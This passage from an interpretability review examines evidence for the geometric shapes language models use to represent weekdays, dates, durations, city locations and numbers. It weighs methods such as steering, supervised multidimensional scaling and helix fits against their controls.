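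A small effect in each layer is enough to produce steps. If every layer increased an activation's distance from the midpoint between two days by 10%, 26 layers would increase it about twelvefold. An activation slightly on Monday's side would end up close to Monday. After layer 28, Llama-3.1-8B has only a few layers left, and they turn the activation almost directly into scores for the next token, so a smooth path of activations changes the scores smoothly. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) relies on the same effect of depth, with perturbations at layer 2 and measurements at the second-to-last layer.

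The two experiments also steered different tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the last token, where the model prepares its answer, and chose a late layer so that the geometry would be fully computed. Gupta and colleagues changed the day named in the prompt. When they reran the arithmetic questions, they could read the starting day perfectly from its own token from layer 2 onwards, but they could not read the answer from the last token with more than 80% accuracy until layer 18. By layer 22, steering the starting day no longer affected the answer. No single layer therefore allows a good comparison of the two tokens. The smooth result concerns the model's answer, while the steps concern the day named in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern on these questions, with steps at the day token at layer 2 and a smooth change at the last token at layer 28.

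### Seven minima

To measure sensitivity at a single point, Gupta and colleagues used the *Jacobian* J, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the layer-28 activation y with respect to the steered activation x. They reduced it to one number, its Frobenius norm:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}$$

If x is nudged a tiny distance in a random direction, the root-mean-square change in y is proportional to this norm. They computed the norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The map has seven minima, each centred on a day. The areas of low sensitivity continue outwards past the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

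They also measured sensitivity to nudges in particular directions, and repeated all the measurements in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Each number below is the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
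| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The contrast is large only for movement along the ring. In the overall norm, it is 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and almost absent in GPT-2 XL.

Earlier work gives the reason to read low sensitivity as a sign of a distinct state. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that trained models have large regions in which changing an activation hardly affects the output, separated by sharp boundaries. Dissimilar prompts fell in different regions, and untrained models had no such regions. Inferring a natural state from low sensitivity is less secure, and Gupta and colleagues say that this inference needs more work. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting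 Basins* (2026) reports that the rate of change at an activation does not by itself distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones. Barriers of rapid change do separate regions of natural activations, while synthetic activations tend to share one region. If that is right, the peaks between the days are better evidence for seven states than the low values at the days.

The steps could also simply reflect the model switching from one output token to the next, since its vocabulary has a token for each of the seven English day names. Gupta and colleagues deliberately used sentences in which a day was an unlikely next word. The seven day tokens had a total probability of 0.021 at the full stop, compared with 0.739 in the arithmetic questions. The logits of the day names still changed a great deal during steering. As a control, they set the logits of all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and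 without a leading space) to minus infinity, removing them from the output. The signal became much weaker, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same sevenfold pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The day names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

Even a clean set of steps would be compatible with a continuous variable, because a model could represent the time of the week continuously and still round it to a day wherever the text needs one. Ruling this out requires looking for inputs that put activations between the days.

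### Clock times and uncertain days

Time of day is the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between days on the circle. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day token. PCA separated the two variables almost completely. The first direction followed the clock, with differences between hours accounting for 99% of the variance along it, while the second and third contained the weekday circle. Almost all the variation among the hour centroids (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

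Within the plane, early hours shifted each day towards the previous one, and late hours towards the next, just as Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B. But the largest shift was 6.30°, and neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the circle represented time evenly, with noon at each day's centroid, midnight would be about 26° away, four times the largest shift. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts. Engels and colleagues did not compare their results with such phrases. They also projected their activations onto the plane of the plain day names, which would have hidden any larger effect of time in other directions.

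Small shifts could still matter if the model used them, so Gupta and colleagues tried to change the hour it predicts. They used prompts that stop just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and averaged the hour over the model's next-token probabilities. Steering up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part along the ring, and steered by the same distance in that direction. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. Since the second intervention worked, insensitive prompts or measurements can't explain the first result. The model represents time of day at the day token, but hardly uses the weekday circle to do so.

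The other candidate is uncertainty about the day. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along their curve, probability passed smoothly between neighbours, so a point halfway might mean "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied the adverbs from "always" and "never" to an even split. At the final full stop, the activations formed two clusters, each on the spoke of one of the named days. As the split became more even, the clusters moved 21% to 27% of the way to the centre of the circle, but not around it towards each other. The average of the two clusters would have fallen between the days, so a plot of centroids alone could have suggested a continuous path.

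Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For adjacent days, the spokes were too close for the clusters to separate cleanly, so this test is weakest for the pairs where a continuous ring would be most natural. An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues on the larger Llama-3.1-70B was broadly consistent with these results. They grouped weekday sums by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, and found a separate circle for each group. The model was less certain of its answers on each successive circle, so its uncertainty corresponded to a change of circle rather than a position between two days.

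### Weekdays in ordinary text

Something other than time or uncertainty might put activations between the days, so Gupta and colleagues turned to the 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day name. They used 16,879 to find the weekday plane at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B and projected the other 32,799 onto it.

The weekday activations appear to form seven separate clusters rather than a continuous ring. The clusters overlapped at first, because activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centroid, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. This scatter could mean that context moves a day around the ring, or that it shifts the whole ring sideways. To distinguish these, the authors made seven versions of each excerpt, identical except for the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each, which removes any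 shift that all seven days share. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared, in nearly the same orientation for every context.

So most of what looked like movement between the days did not depend on which day was named. However, the subtraction assumes that a shared shift has no meaning, though it might have some, and six of the seven versions of each excerpt are sentences that nobody wrote. The excerpts also had to end in a day name, which excludes words such as "weekend". Within those limits, the test covers a much wider range of contexts than any set of templates, and none of those contexts systematically filled the gaps between the days.

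This correction to the weekday circle came from labelled activations. Engels and colleagues' label-free search had already found groups of latents that showed seven separate clusters, but a gap in such a plot is hard to interpret because the missing values may have their own latents in another group. Time of day would probably have been in a separate group, since its main direction is at 88° to the weekday plane. To learn what the gaps meant, Gupta and colleagues had to name candidates for what might fill them, write prompts for each and include controls unrelated to time. Their FineWeb test also relied on labels, because they selected excerpts by their last word. But they did not choose the contexts, so they could check their fitted shape against text they had not designed to produce it.

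They tested only weekdays, and reported the clock, uncertainty and FineWeb tests only for Llama-3.1-8B. They acknowledge that a concept with seven fixed values is especially likely to appear as seven separate states, and that a continuous concept, such as colour, may behave differently.

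## Dates, durations and cities: choosing among candidate shapes

The circular regression for weekdays scores only the circle, so a good result can't rule out that a different shape would have fitted just as well. Tiblias and colleagues built a labelled fit, *supervised multidimensional scaling*, that scores several candidate shapes on the same measure. It is the most developed labelled fit so far, and its main strength is that it can show when another shape fits better than the one the researchers expected.

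### From labels to a score

The method needs a numerical label for each activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For calendar dates, 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. A candidate shape is then a rule for how far apart two labels should be. On a line, the distance between labels y_i and y_j is |y_i − y_j|, which puts 31 December as far as possible from 1 January. On a circle of radius 1, it is the length of the *chord*, the straight line between two points on the circle:

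$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\left(\pi\,|y_i - y_j|\right)$$

Two dates half a year apart get a distance of 2, the full diameter, and the end of December meets the start of January.

A linear map W should now give the activations x these same distances. The ideal map would minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

Minimising this directly takes too much computation, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate it in two steps. First, *classical multidimensional scaling* turns the table of ideal distances into coordinates. It squares the distances to get a matrix D, subtracts row and column averages with a centring matrix H, and splits the result into eigenvectors V and eigenvalues Λ:

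$$-\tfrac{1}{2}HDH = V\Lambda V^\top, \qquad Y = V_m\Lambda_m^{1/2}$$

The m largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors give each label a position Y in m dimensions, with m = 3 throughout the main experiments. A ridge regression then finds the W that brings the activations closest to those positions. When the expected shape is a circle, the positions lie on a circle, so this step is close to the circular regression for weekdays. But it uses the whole activation instead of five PCA directions, so only held-out data can show whether the fit is more than overfitting.

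The held-out score is the *stress* S, the mismatch between the distances W produces and the ideal ones, as a share of the total:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i-x_j)\| - d(y_i,y_j)\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i,y_j)^2}$$

The results appear as −log S, so higher is better. A score of 2.3 means the mismatch is about a tenth of the total.

Two of the seven candidate shapes are lines and two are semicircles, with one of each using the labels as they stand and the other using their logarithms. The remaining three are the circle, a discrete version of the circle, and the *cluster*, in which any two different labels are equally far apart. Tiblias and colleagues tried every candidate on every variable and in every layer, so the procedure doesn't assume that dates form circles. They also compared three positions in the text: the last token of the date or time, the last token of the prompt, and the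 answer.

### The winners

The prompts describe three people who each do something at a different time, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "The first person that donated clothes was". Five datasets cover dates, times of day, durations, frequencies ("every 3 weeks") and 20th-century events. Three variants use the same kind of description, but the task is to name who acted in a given season, in a cold or warm month, or in a given part of the day. The names and actions change between prompts, which makes the text more varied than the weekday templates of Engels and colleagues. Pairs of date prompts have an average BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for pairs of weekday prompts.

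The main results come from five instruction-tuned models: Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba and Gemma 2 2B from Google. The fits use at most 500 activations per task, all from questions the model answered correctly. The last column of this table gives the winning shape's score after the researchers shuffled the labels, which they did for the three smallest models.

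| Variable | Winning shape | Winning score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle in all five models | 2.48–3.27 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Time of day | circle in four, semicircle in one | 1.14–1.48 | 0.68–0.99 |
| Duration | logarithmic line in all five | 2.81–3.39 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Frequency | logarithmic line in all five | 3.73–3.93 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Event, 1900–2000 | semicircle in all five | 1.96–2.64 | 0.48–0.74 |
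| Season | cluster in all five | 6.05–8.50 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Part of the day | cluster in all five | 6.18–8.80 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Cold or warm month | no clear winner | 6.02–7.55 | 0.21–0.38 |

The models agree surprisingly well, given that three companies trained them. The same shapes also mostly fit best in base versions of the three smallest models. The exceptions were mainly for dated events, where two of the three base models answered only 1% of the questions correctly.

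Tiblias and colleagues also conclude that a model reshapes its representation to suit the question. With similar sentences about dates, the activations at the end of the prompt form a ring when the question is about who came first and separate clusters when it is about the season. But the labels change along with the question. In the season task each activation is labelled with one of four seasons, so the fit is to four groups and doesn't use the day of the year. Showing that the ring has gone would require fitting the day of the year to the activations from the season prompts.

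### How much a win means

All the candidates share one score, but they don't start level. When scatter displaces two projected points, the distance between them changes mainly through the part of the displacement along the line that joins them. Suppose a regression explains a share R² of the variation in k target coordinates, and the scatter that remains is small and equal in every direction. Then, roughly,

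$$S \approx \frac{1-R^2}{k}$$

A circle has two coordinates and a line has one, so at the same R² the circle's score is higher by up to log 2, or about 0.69. On dates, the circle beat the plain line by 0.41 to 0.60 in the seven models in the researchers' largest comparison. With this much scatter, the advantage from the extra coordinate is smaller than log 2 suggests, but it could still account for most of that margin.

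The semicircle is a fairer comparison for the circle because it also has two coordinates, although one varies much less than the other. Unlike the circle, it does not connect December back to January. The circle fit better in all seven models, by 0.07 to 0.23, which is modest but consistent evidence that the models represent the year as a closed loop.

Even a close fit to a date circle would not show that the model distinguishes days within a month. If a network represented only the month, with the twelve months evenly spaced around a circle and every day of May at the same point, its activations would still explain about 98% of the variation around the ideal circle of 365 dates, because no date is more than about 15° from the middle of its month. The fits in the table are much looser. They are compatible with the month circle that Engels and colleagues had already found, plus noise, and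 don't show that the model represents 3 May and 27 May differently.

Comparing candidate shapes is even less informative for variables with only a few values. A map from thousands of dimensions can send four well-separated groups of activations to almost any four targets, which is a more severe form of the problem with the seven weekdays. On the season task, every candidate except the discrete circle scored about 6 or more in every model. The discrete circle scored between 2.83 and 3.05, probably because of how it is defined. If its distances count steps around the ring, neighbouring points must be one step apart and opposite points two steps apart. No four points in ordinary space have those distances, and even a perfect square of activations would score only about 2.9.

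The cluster is at a similar disadvantage on dates. At most four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, so the cluster cannot fit 365 dates, and we can't learn anything about the model from its score of about 0.5. With two values, cold and warm, six of the seven candidates score the same because each is just a pair of points. The circle scores exactly zero, presumably because labels 0 and 1 fall on the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler methods for variables with two values.

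The scores also lie close together. The researchers repeated a ten-fold cross-validation five times, fitting on nine tenths of the activations and scoring the rest. On most tasks, they could not statistically separate the winner from the candidates in second to fourth place. They then ran 500 *bootstrap* rounds, each time fitting the shapes to a random resample of the activations and scoring them on those left out. This separated the winner from the rest on every task except cold and warm months. But all 500 rounds draw on the same few hundred activations. More rounds make the average score more precise without adding new activations, so even a tiny difference will eventually become significant if it is consistent. The test therefore shows which candidate has the higher average on these activations, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

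### Logarithmic durations

For durations, the logarithmic line scored much higher than the other candidate shapes. In Llama-3.2-3B, its bootstrap score was 2.94, against 2.35 for the logarithmic semicircle and 1.87 for the plain line. The two lines each have one coordinate, so the number of coordinates can't explain the gap between their scores.

The choice of durations might explain why a logarithmic line fits better than a linear one. The dataset runs from one day to four years, and more than half of its expressions are a month or shorter. These fall within the first 2% of a linear line but take up nearly half of a logarithmic one. Any model that clearly separates a day from a month will therefore fit the logarithmic line better, even if its spacing isn't exactly logarithmic. Tiblias and colleagues concede that their labels are logarithmically spaced and that the compression could be an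 artefact of the synthetic data.

They describe the pattern as roughly equal spacing from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years. A simple ranking of the four units would look the same. A model could place "3 weeks" in a week region and "3 months" in a month region without representing either length in days. The list of candidate shapes included neither a ranking of units nor another compressed scale, such as a square root, so the logarithmic line was the only straight candidate that left noticeable space between short durations. Other work reports logarithmic compression of ordinary numbers, which makes the result plausible but is also why the logarithmic line was on the list.

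### What shuffled labels rule out

A regression with thousands of coefficients and only a few hundred activations can fit almost any shape, so Tiblias and colleagues repeated their fits with shuffled labels. One test used two labels, the length of an event and its starting day, with a flat sheet as the target shape. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sheet scored 2.173 with the true labels and 0.469 with shuffled ones. The gap was similar in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B.

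The shuffled labels did not score well, so the method cannot force arbitrary labels into a sheet. The activations must therefore contain information about length and starting day that carries over to sentences outside the fit.

Beating shuffled labels doesn't show that the sheet is the right shape, because a wrong shape can easily beat them too, as long as nearby labels tend to have nearby activations. The plain line was a losing candidate for dates, yet it scored 1.85 in Llama-3.2-3B, while the circle with shuffled labels scored only about 1.0. The sheet also had no rival, because plain linear distance was the only rule on the list that could take two labels.

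A harder control would scramble the values consistently, as with the scrambled weekdays, so that every 3 May became, say, 19 October. The researchers must have shuffled the labels separately for each sentence, because swapping the four seasons consistently would not change a cluster's score, and their cluster score fell by more than four points.

The shuffled-label control also helps identify top-ranked shapes that fit poorly, since a ranking puts some shape first even when none fits. For time of day, the circle in Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.21 with true labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones, and in Qwen2.5-3B the gap was only 0.07. The bootstrap still ranked the circle first in both models by a clear statistical margin. Tiblias and colleagues report that they found no well-organised shape at the end of these prompts, although there was a clear circle earlier, at the last token of the time itself.

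Shuffled scores also differ by shape. Circles scored 0.8 to 1.0 in all three models, while logarithmic lines never scored above 0.52. Distances between points on a circle vary less than distances along a line, so a random cloud of points matches a circle better. The researchers report this control only for the winning shape of each task. Running it for all seven shapes would show how much of each margin comes from the shapes themselves rather than the activations.

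### Noise and correct answers

Tiblias and colleagues then tested whether the models use the fitted subspaces. They chose the three tasks on which Llama-3.2-3B was most accurate (dates, seasons and parts of the day) and added random noise to the first-layer activation at the last token of the date or time. Increasing the noise in the fitted subspace steadily reduced accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect below about 100 dimensions. The noise also affected later tokens, where the ring became less orderly but did not vanish completely.

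The experiment shows that the fitted subspace carries information the model needs, but it shows much less about the shape. Noise in a subspace blurs the date however the dates are arranged inside it, so adding noise to a subspace fitted to a line or a semicircle might have done the same damage. The noise was also added in the first layer, where the activation of the last token ("May" in "the 16th of May") is still close to the model's fixed vector for that word, so blurring it is not very different from blurring the word. Tiblias and colleagues say that interventions in later layers had a weaker effect. Moving an activation from one date to another around the ring, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays, would have tested the shape more directly.

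They also report that models answer better on tasks where the shape fits better. Across the three instruction-tuned Llama models, which they chose because only these did better than chance, the Spearman correlation between score and accuracy was 0.513 (p = 0.017) and the Pearson correlation was 0.560. In the main analysis, which used the smallest Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the correlation was −0.034.

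Even the positive result may depend more on the tasks than on the shapes. It appears to cover three models and seven tasks, leaving out cold and warm months. The season and part-of-day tasks have by far the highest scores, mostly because they have only four labels, and they are also among the tasks the models answer best. Without those two tasks, the Pearson correlation over the remaining 15 points in the published table drops to about 0.19. That leaves little evidence that models answer better when the ring is better or the line is straighter.

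### Where the candidates came from

The seven candidate shapes came from earlier papers, and the selected shapes matched those papers' findings: circles for cyclical variables, lines for quantities that grow, and clusters for categories. Tiblias and colleagues treat this agreement as support for their method, but it is weaker support than it seems because the method could only select shapes already in the literature.

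Comparing candidate shapes does protect against one kind of confirmation bias, since a researcher who expected a circle for durations would have seen another shape fit better. The word statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied also give an independent reason to expect some of the shapes. The geometry survived even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects the use of many other words. A list of candidates based on such a theory would be less arbitrary than one based on earlier plots, but the comparison would still be limited to the shapes on the list.

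In an early abstract, the researchers presented the method as a way "to automatically discover feature manifolds". In the published version, they describe comparing hypotheses, and they write in the conclusion that the method "tests candidate geometric hypotheses rather than discovering entirely new ones". They add that failing to find a single best shape should prompt new hypotheses. This advice is sensible but doesn't cover the more dangerous case, in which one wrong candidate clearly beats the others.

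Dates may be an example. A model could represent a date such as 16 May on two separate circles, one for the month and one for the day of the month, which together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The date circle would still fit better than lines and clusters, because the month accounts for nearly all of a date's position in the year. The torus was not among the seven candidates. It has since been added to the software library, UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, along with a spiral, a Klein bottle, a hierarchy and several others. The longer list makes it less likely that a wrong shape wins because the right one is missing. It also makes it more likely that a shape wins by chance, and the library now includes the statistical tests for comparing candidates.

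### From a plane to a sphere

For cities, an earlier labelled fit used one shape, and a later comparison found that another matched better. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted latitude and longitude, they treated the world as a flat rectangle. Fiji, at 178° east, and Samoa, at 172° west, are neighbours in the Pacific but lie at opposite edges of such a map. Few well-known places are near the 180° meridian, so the error barely lowers R².

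Gurnee and Tegmark's results hint that the plane was not quite right. They repeated the regression with a small neural network as the readout, which can fit nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. For world places, R² rose in all three sizes of Llama-2, from 0.911 to 0.926 in the largest. For places in New York City, it fell in all three, from 0.359 to 0.312 in the largest. If a model represents places on a globe, latitude and longitude are nonlinear functions of the model's coordinates, so a nonlinear readout should help for the world but not for one city, where the Earth is nearly flat. The gains are small, and Gurnee and Tegmark reasonably took them as evidence that a linear readout is enough. The city data also had fewer places and much noisier fits, so the pattern could have other causes.

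Tiblias and colleagues tested the alternatives directly. Their prompts place three people in three cities and ask who lives closest to one of them. They recorded the activation at the name of that person's city and compared four candidates. For the sphere, each city with latitude φ and longitude λ gets the position

$$(x, y, z) = r\,(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\; \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\; \sin\varphi)$$

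and the distance between two cities is the straight line through the Earth. The cylinder wraps longitude around a circle but keeps latitude as a height, so that lines of longitude never meet at the poles. The fourth candidate uses distances along the Earth's surface. These are the held-out scores:

| Model | Plane | Cylinder | Surface distances | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.931 | 2.071 | 2.118 | 2.285 |
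| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.768 | 1.906 | 1.975 | 2.135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.947 | 2.070 | 2.073 | 2.248 |

The sphere had the best score in every model. Its lead over the plane was 0.30 to 0.37, meaning its mismatch was 26% to 31% smaller. But the sphere has three coordinates and the plane has two. The extra coordinate alone could produce a lead of up to log 1.5, or about 0.41, so it may explain the sphere's entire lead.

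The cylinder is the better comparison, because it also has three coordinates and joins the two edges of the map. The sphere scored 0.18 to 0.23 higher, reducing the mismatch by 16% to 20%. This is the best evidence in the table for a globe, although the cylinder's score depends on the height-to-width ratio the researchers chose. The surface distances describe the same globe as the sphere, and their lower score probably reflects the method more than the models. No arrangement of points in flat space exactly reproduces distances along a curved surface, so this candidate could not have reached a perfect score.

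It is also unclear whether the models use a globe for anything. The three models answered 55%, 51% and 49% of the questions correctly, and guessing between the two possible answers would get half right. Gurnee and Tegmark had somewhat better evidence that models use a representation of time than either study has that they use a globe. They found single neurons whose weights point along their fitted directions, and when they fixed the activity of one such neuron at different values, Llama-2-7b dated a song, film or book to a different decade.

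*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also supports a loop in longitude, reporting a stronger correlation (r = 0.931) in its test of longitude as a circle. Its inputs included the country along with the city, as in "Manhattan, United States", so a representation of countries alone might produce much of this correlation.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that there is a single correct shape. The researchers trained models from scratch on geometry problems about real city coordinates, with random numbers in place of city names. They tried spherical coordinates first, then chose a flat map because it was easier to read out. They argue that a nonlinear network has to build its own internal layout from those numbers, and that nothing forces this layout to be a plane, a sphere or any other particular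 shape, whatever the geometry of the real world.

Gurnee and Tegmark already suspected that the model's layout was not the one they fitted. When they used only the leading PCA directions, they needed far fewer directions to predict the order of places accurately than to predict their coordinates. This suggested that the model may represent places in its own coordinates, which the regression then has to convert to degrees. They conjectured that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods, and represents each place as a combination of the points nearest to it. Such a mesh covering a globe would probably score well as a sphere, and comparing smooth surfaces would not reveal the reference points. Gurnee and Tegmark proposed searching for them in the model's own coordinates, perhaps with sparse autoencoders.

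## Numbers and calendar arithmetic

For whole numbers, different groups have fitted a line, a logarithmic line, a circle for each digit and a helix, and all four fitted well. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so these shapes can all be present at once, and a good fit for one is not evidence against the others. Llama-3.1-8B also uses its representation of numbers for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which month is six months after August.

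### Even and logarithmic lines

A line is the obvious shape to expect for a quantity. A linear readout predicts the number n from the activation x as w·x + b, where regression fits the direction w and the constant b. Zhu, Dai and Sui fitted such a readout in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2025). Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, note that the readout's predictions correlated strongly with the true values but were seldom exact, so a line alone can't explain how models do exact arithmetic.

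A strong correlation also gives little information about the spacing along the line. If a model placed the numbers from 1 to some large maximum on a perfectly logarithmic line, a linear readout of that line would still reach an R² of about 0.75.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested the spacing directly. They took their shape from psychology, where a long-standing hypothesis holds that people perceive numbers on a logarithmic scale, with small numbers farther apart than large ones. They gave six models prompts such as "17=17, 1003=1003, 95=95, 9987=" and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers came from the range 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. In each model, they took the first PCA direction at the layer where it captured the most variation, computed each group's average position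 f along it, and fitted the gaps between successive groups:

$$f_{i+1} - f_i \approx \alpha\,\beta^{\,i}$$

Each group's numbers are roughly ten times as large as those of the group before. Even spacing would therefore make each gap ten times the previous one (β = 10), while logarithmic spacing would make all the gaps equal (β = 1). The measured values of β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, far closer to logarithmic spacing than to even. The direction also put the numbers in nearly the right order in five of the six models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93, but the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.41.

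They repeated the analysis with *partial least squares*, a labelled method that finds the direction along which the activations vary most closely with the numbers. β rose in every model, to between 1.15 and 14.87. Because the targets were evenly spaced, the regression favoured directions that stretch the large numbers apart, which hid the compression that PCA had shown without labels.

However, the compression may come from the numbers' length, a simpler cause than a sense of magnitude. The numbers gain one digit on average from one group to the next, so a model that represented only their length would also score close to β = 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues partly controlled for this with strings of random letters that matched the numbers in length. The first PCA direction captured 16% to 24% of the variation among the letter strings, compared with 31% to 60% for numbers, so length isn't the whole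 explanation. But in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, β was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, and the letter strings were almost as well ordered, so that model's compressed line may mostly reflect length.

*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) found roughly logarithmic spacing in ALBERT, an older language model, and suggests that how often different numbers appear in text may be another cause of this spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reconciles the linear and logarithmic findings by pointing out that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear readout can succeed on it.

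That study also planned to search for periodic structure, but only if its linear, logarithmic and power-law curves fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.20. Every R² exceeded 0.68, so it did not run the search. This rule could miss periodic structure that exists alongside a curve, because a line could account for most of the variation in one measure of the representation while other dimensions contain a set of circles.

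### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva chose which shape to fit after looking at a model's mistakes. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. When the right answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If it added magnitudes with a little noise, most of its wrong answers should be close to the right one.

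Comparisons showed the same pattern. The model picked the larger of two numbers 94% of the time when they differed only in the units digit and 92% of the time when they differed only in the hundreds digit, although the gap was a hundred times as wide in the second case.

They therefore fitted a separate circle to each digit. For a digit t in base b, the target is

$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right)$$

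The method is the circular regression used for weekdays, applied to digits instead of days and without PCA. It was fitted on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. The base-10 circles recovered 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all layers from the third onwards. In most other bases from 2 to 14, accuracy was at most about 20%.

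The other bases are a good control because the regression has the same freedom in each. Base 9 and base 11 also need up to four digits for these numbers and allow almost the same error in the angle, so only the base distinguishes them from base 10. Of the other bases, base 5 did best, which makes sense because a number's last digit in base 5 follows from its last decimal digit. Levy and Geva also tried a single circle for the whole value (base 2,000), which recovered fewer than 1% of the numbers. This comparison is less fair because neighbouring values on such a circle are only 0.18° apart, so even a good circle would rarely give the exact number.

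Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so the digits found in it could simply reflect how it splits text into tokens. Finding digits in Llama 3 8B is more surprising because it has a single token for every number from 0 to 999. At Llama's best layer, the circles also identified 68.6% of the numbers written as words from "zero" to "fifty", without refitting.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers came close. A comparable intervention along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. Even this result required multiplying the flipped part by 19, the largest factor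 at which the model still answered with a number. Levy and Geva suspected that the model might also represent the number in other, redundant forms.

### A helix with four periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based more of the expected shape on the data. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its activations, which splits the changes from number to number into waves and measures the strength of each. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a fourth period, 100, partly because its wave was strong and partly because we count in base 10. They also plotted each number's position along the first PCA direction. The plot jumped sharply at 100, so they used only the numbers from 0 to 99, for which it was roughly a straight line.

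A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. Their *generalized helix* has one line and four circles:

$$x_a \approx C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big]^{\top}$$

The regression fits a matrix C that maps these nine functions of the number a to an activation. It predicts the activation from the number, the reverse of the readouts above. A poor fit therefore leaves much of the activation unexplained, and the researchers can put the predicted activation into the model to see whether it works.

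That was their main test. They took an addition prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the complete real activation, its first nine PCA components, or a polynomial curve with nine terms. The table gives the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J:

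| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Nine PCA components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation and clearly beat PCA with the same number of dimensions. The researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, a control that was missing for weekdays. That helix had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it works for every ordering.

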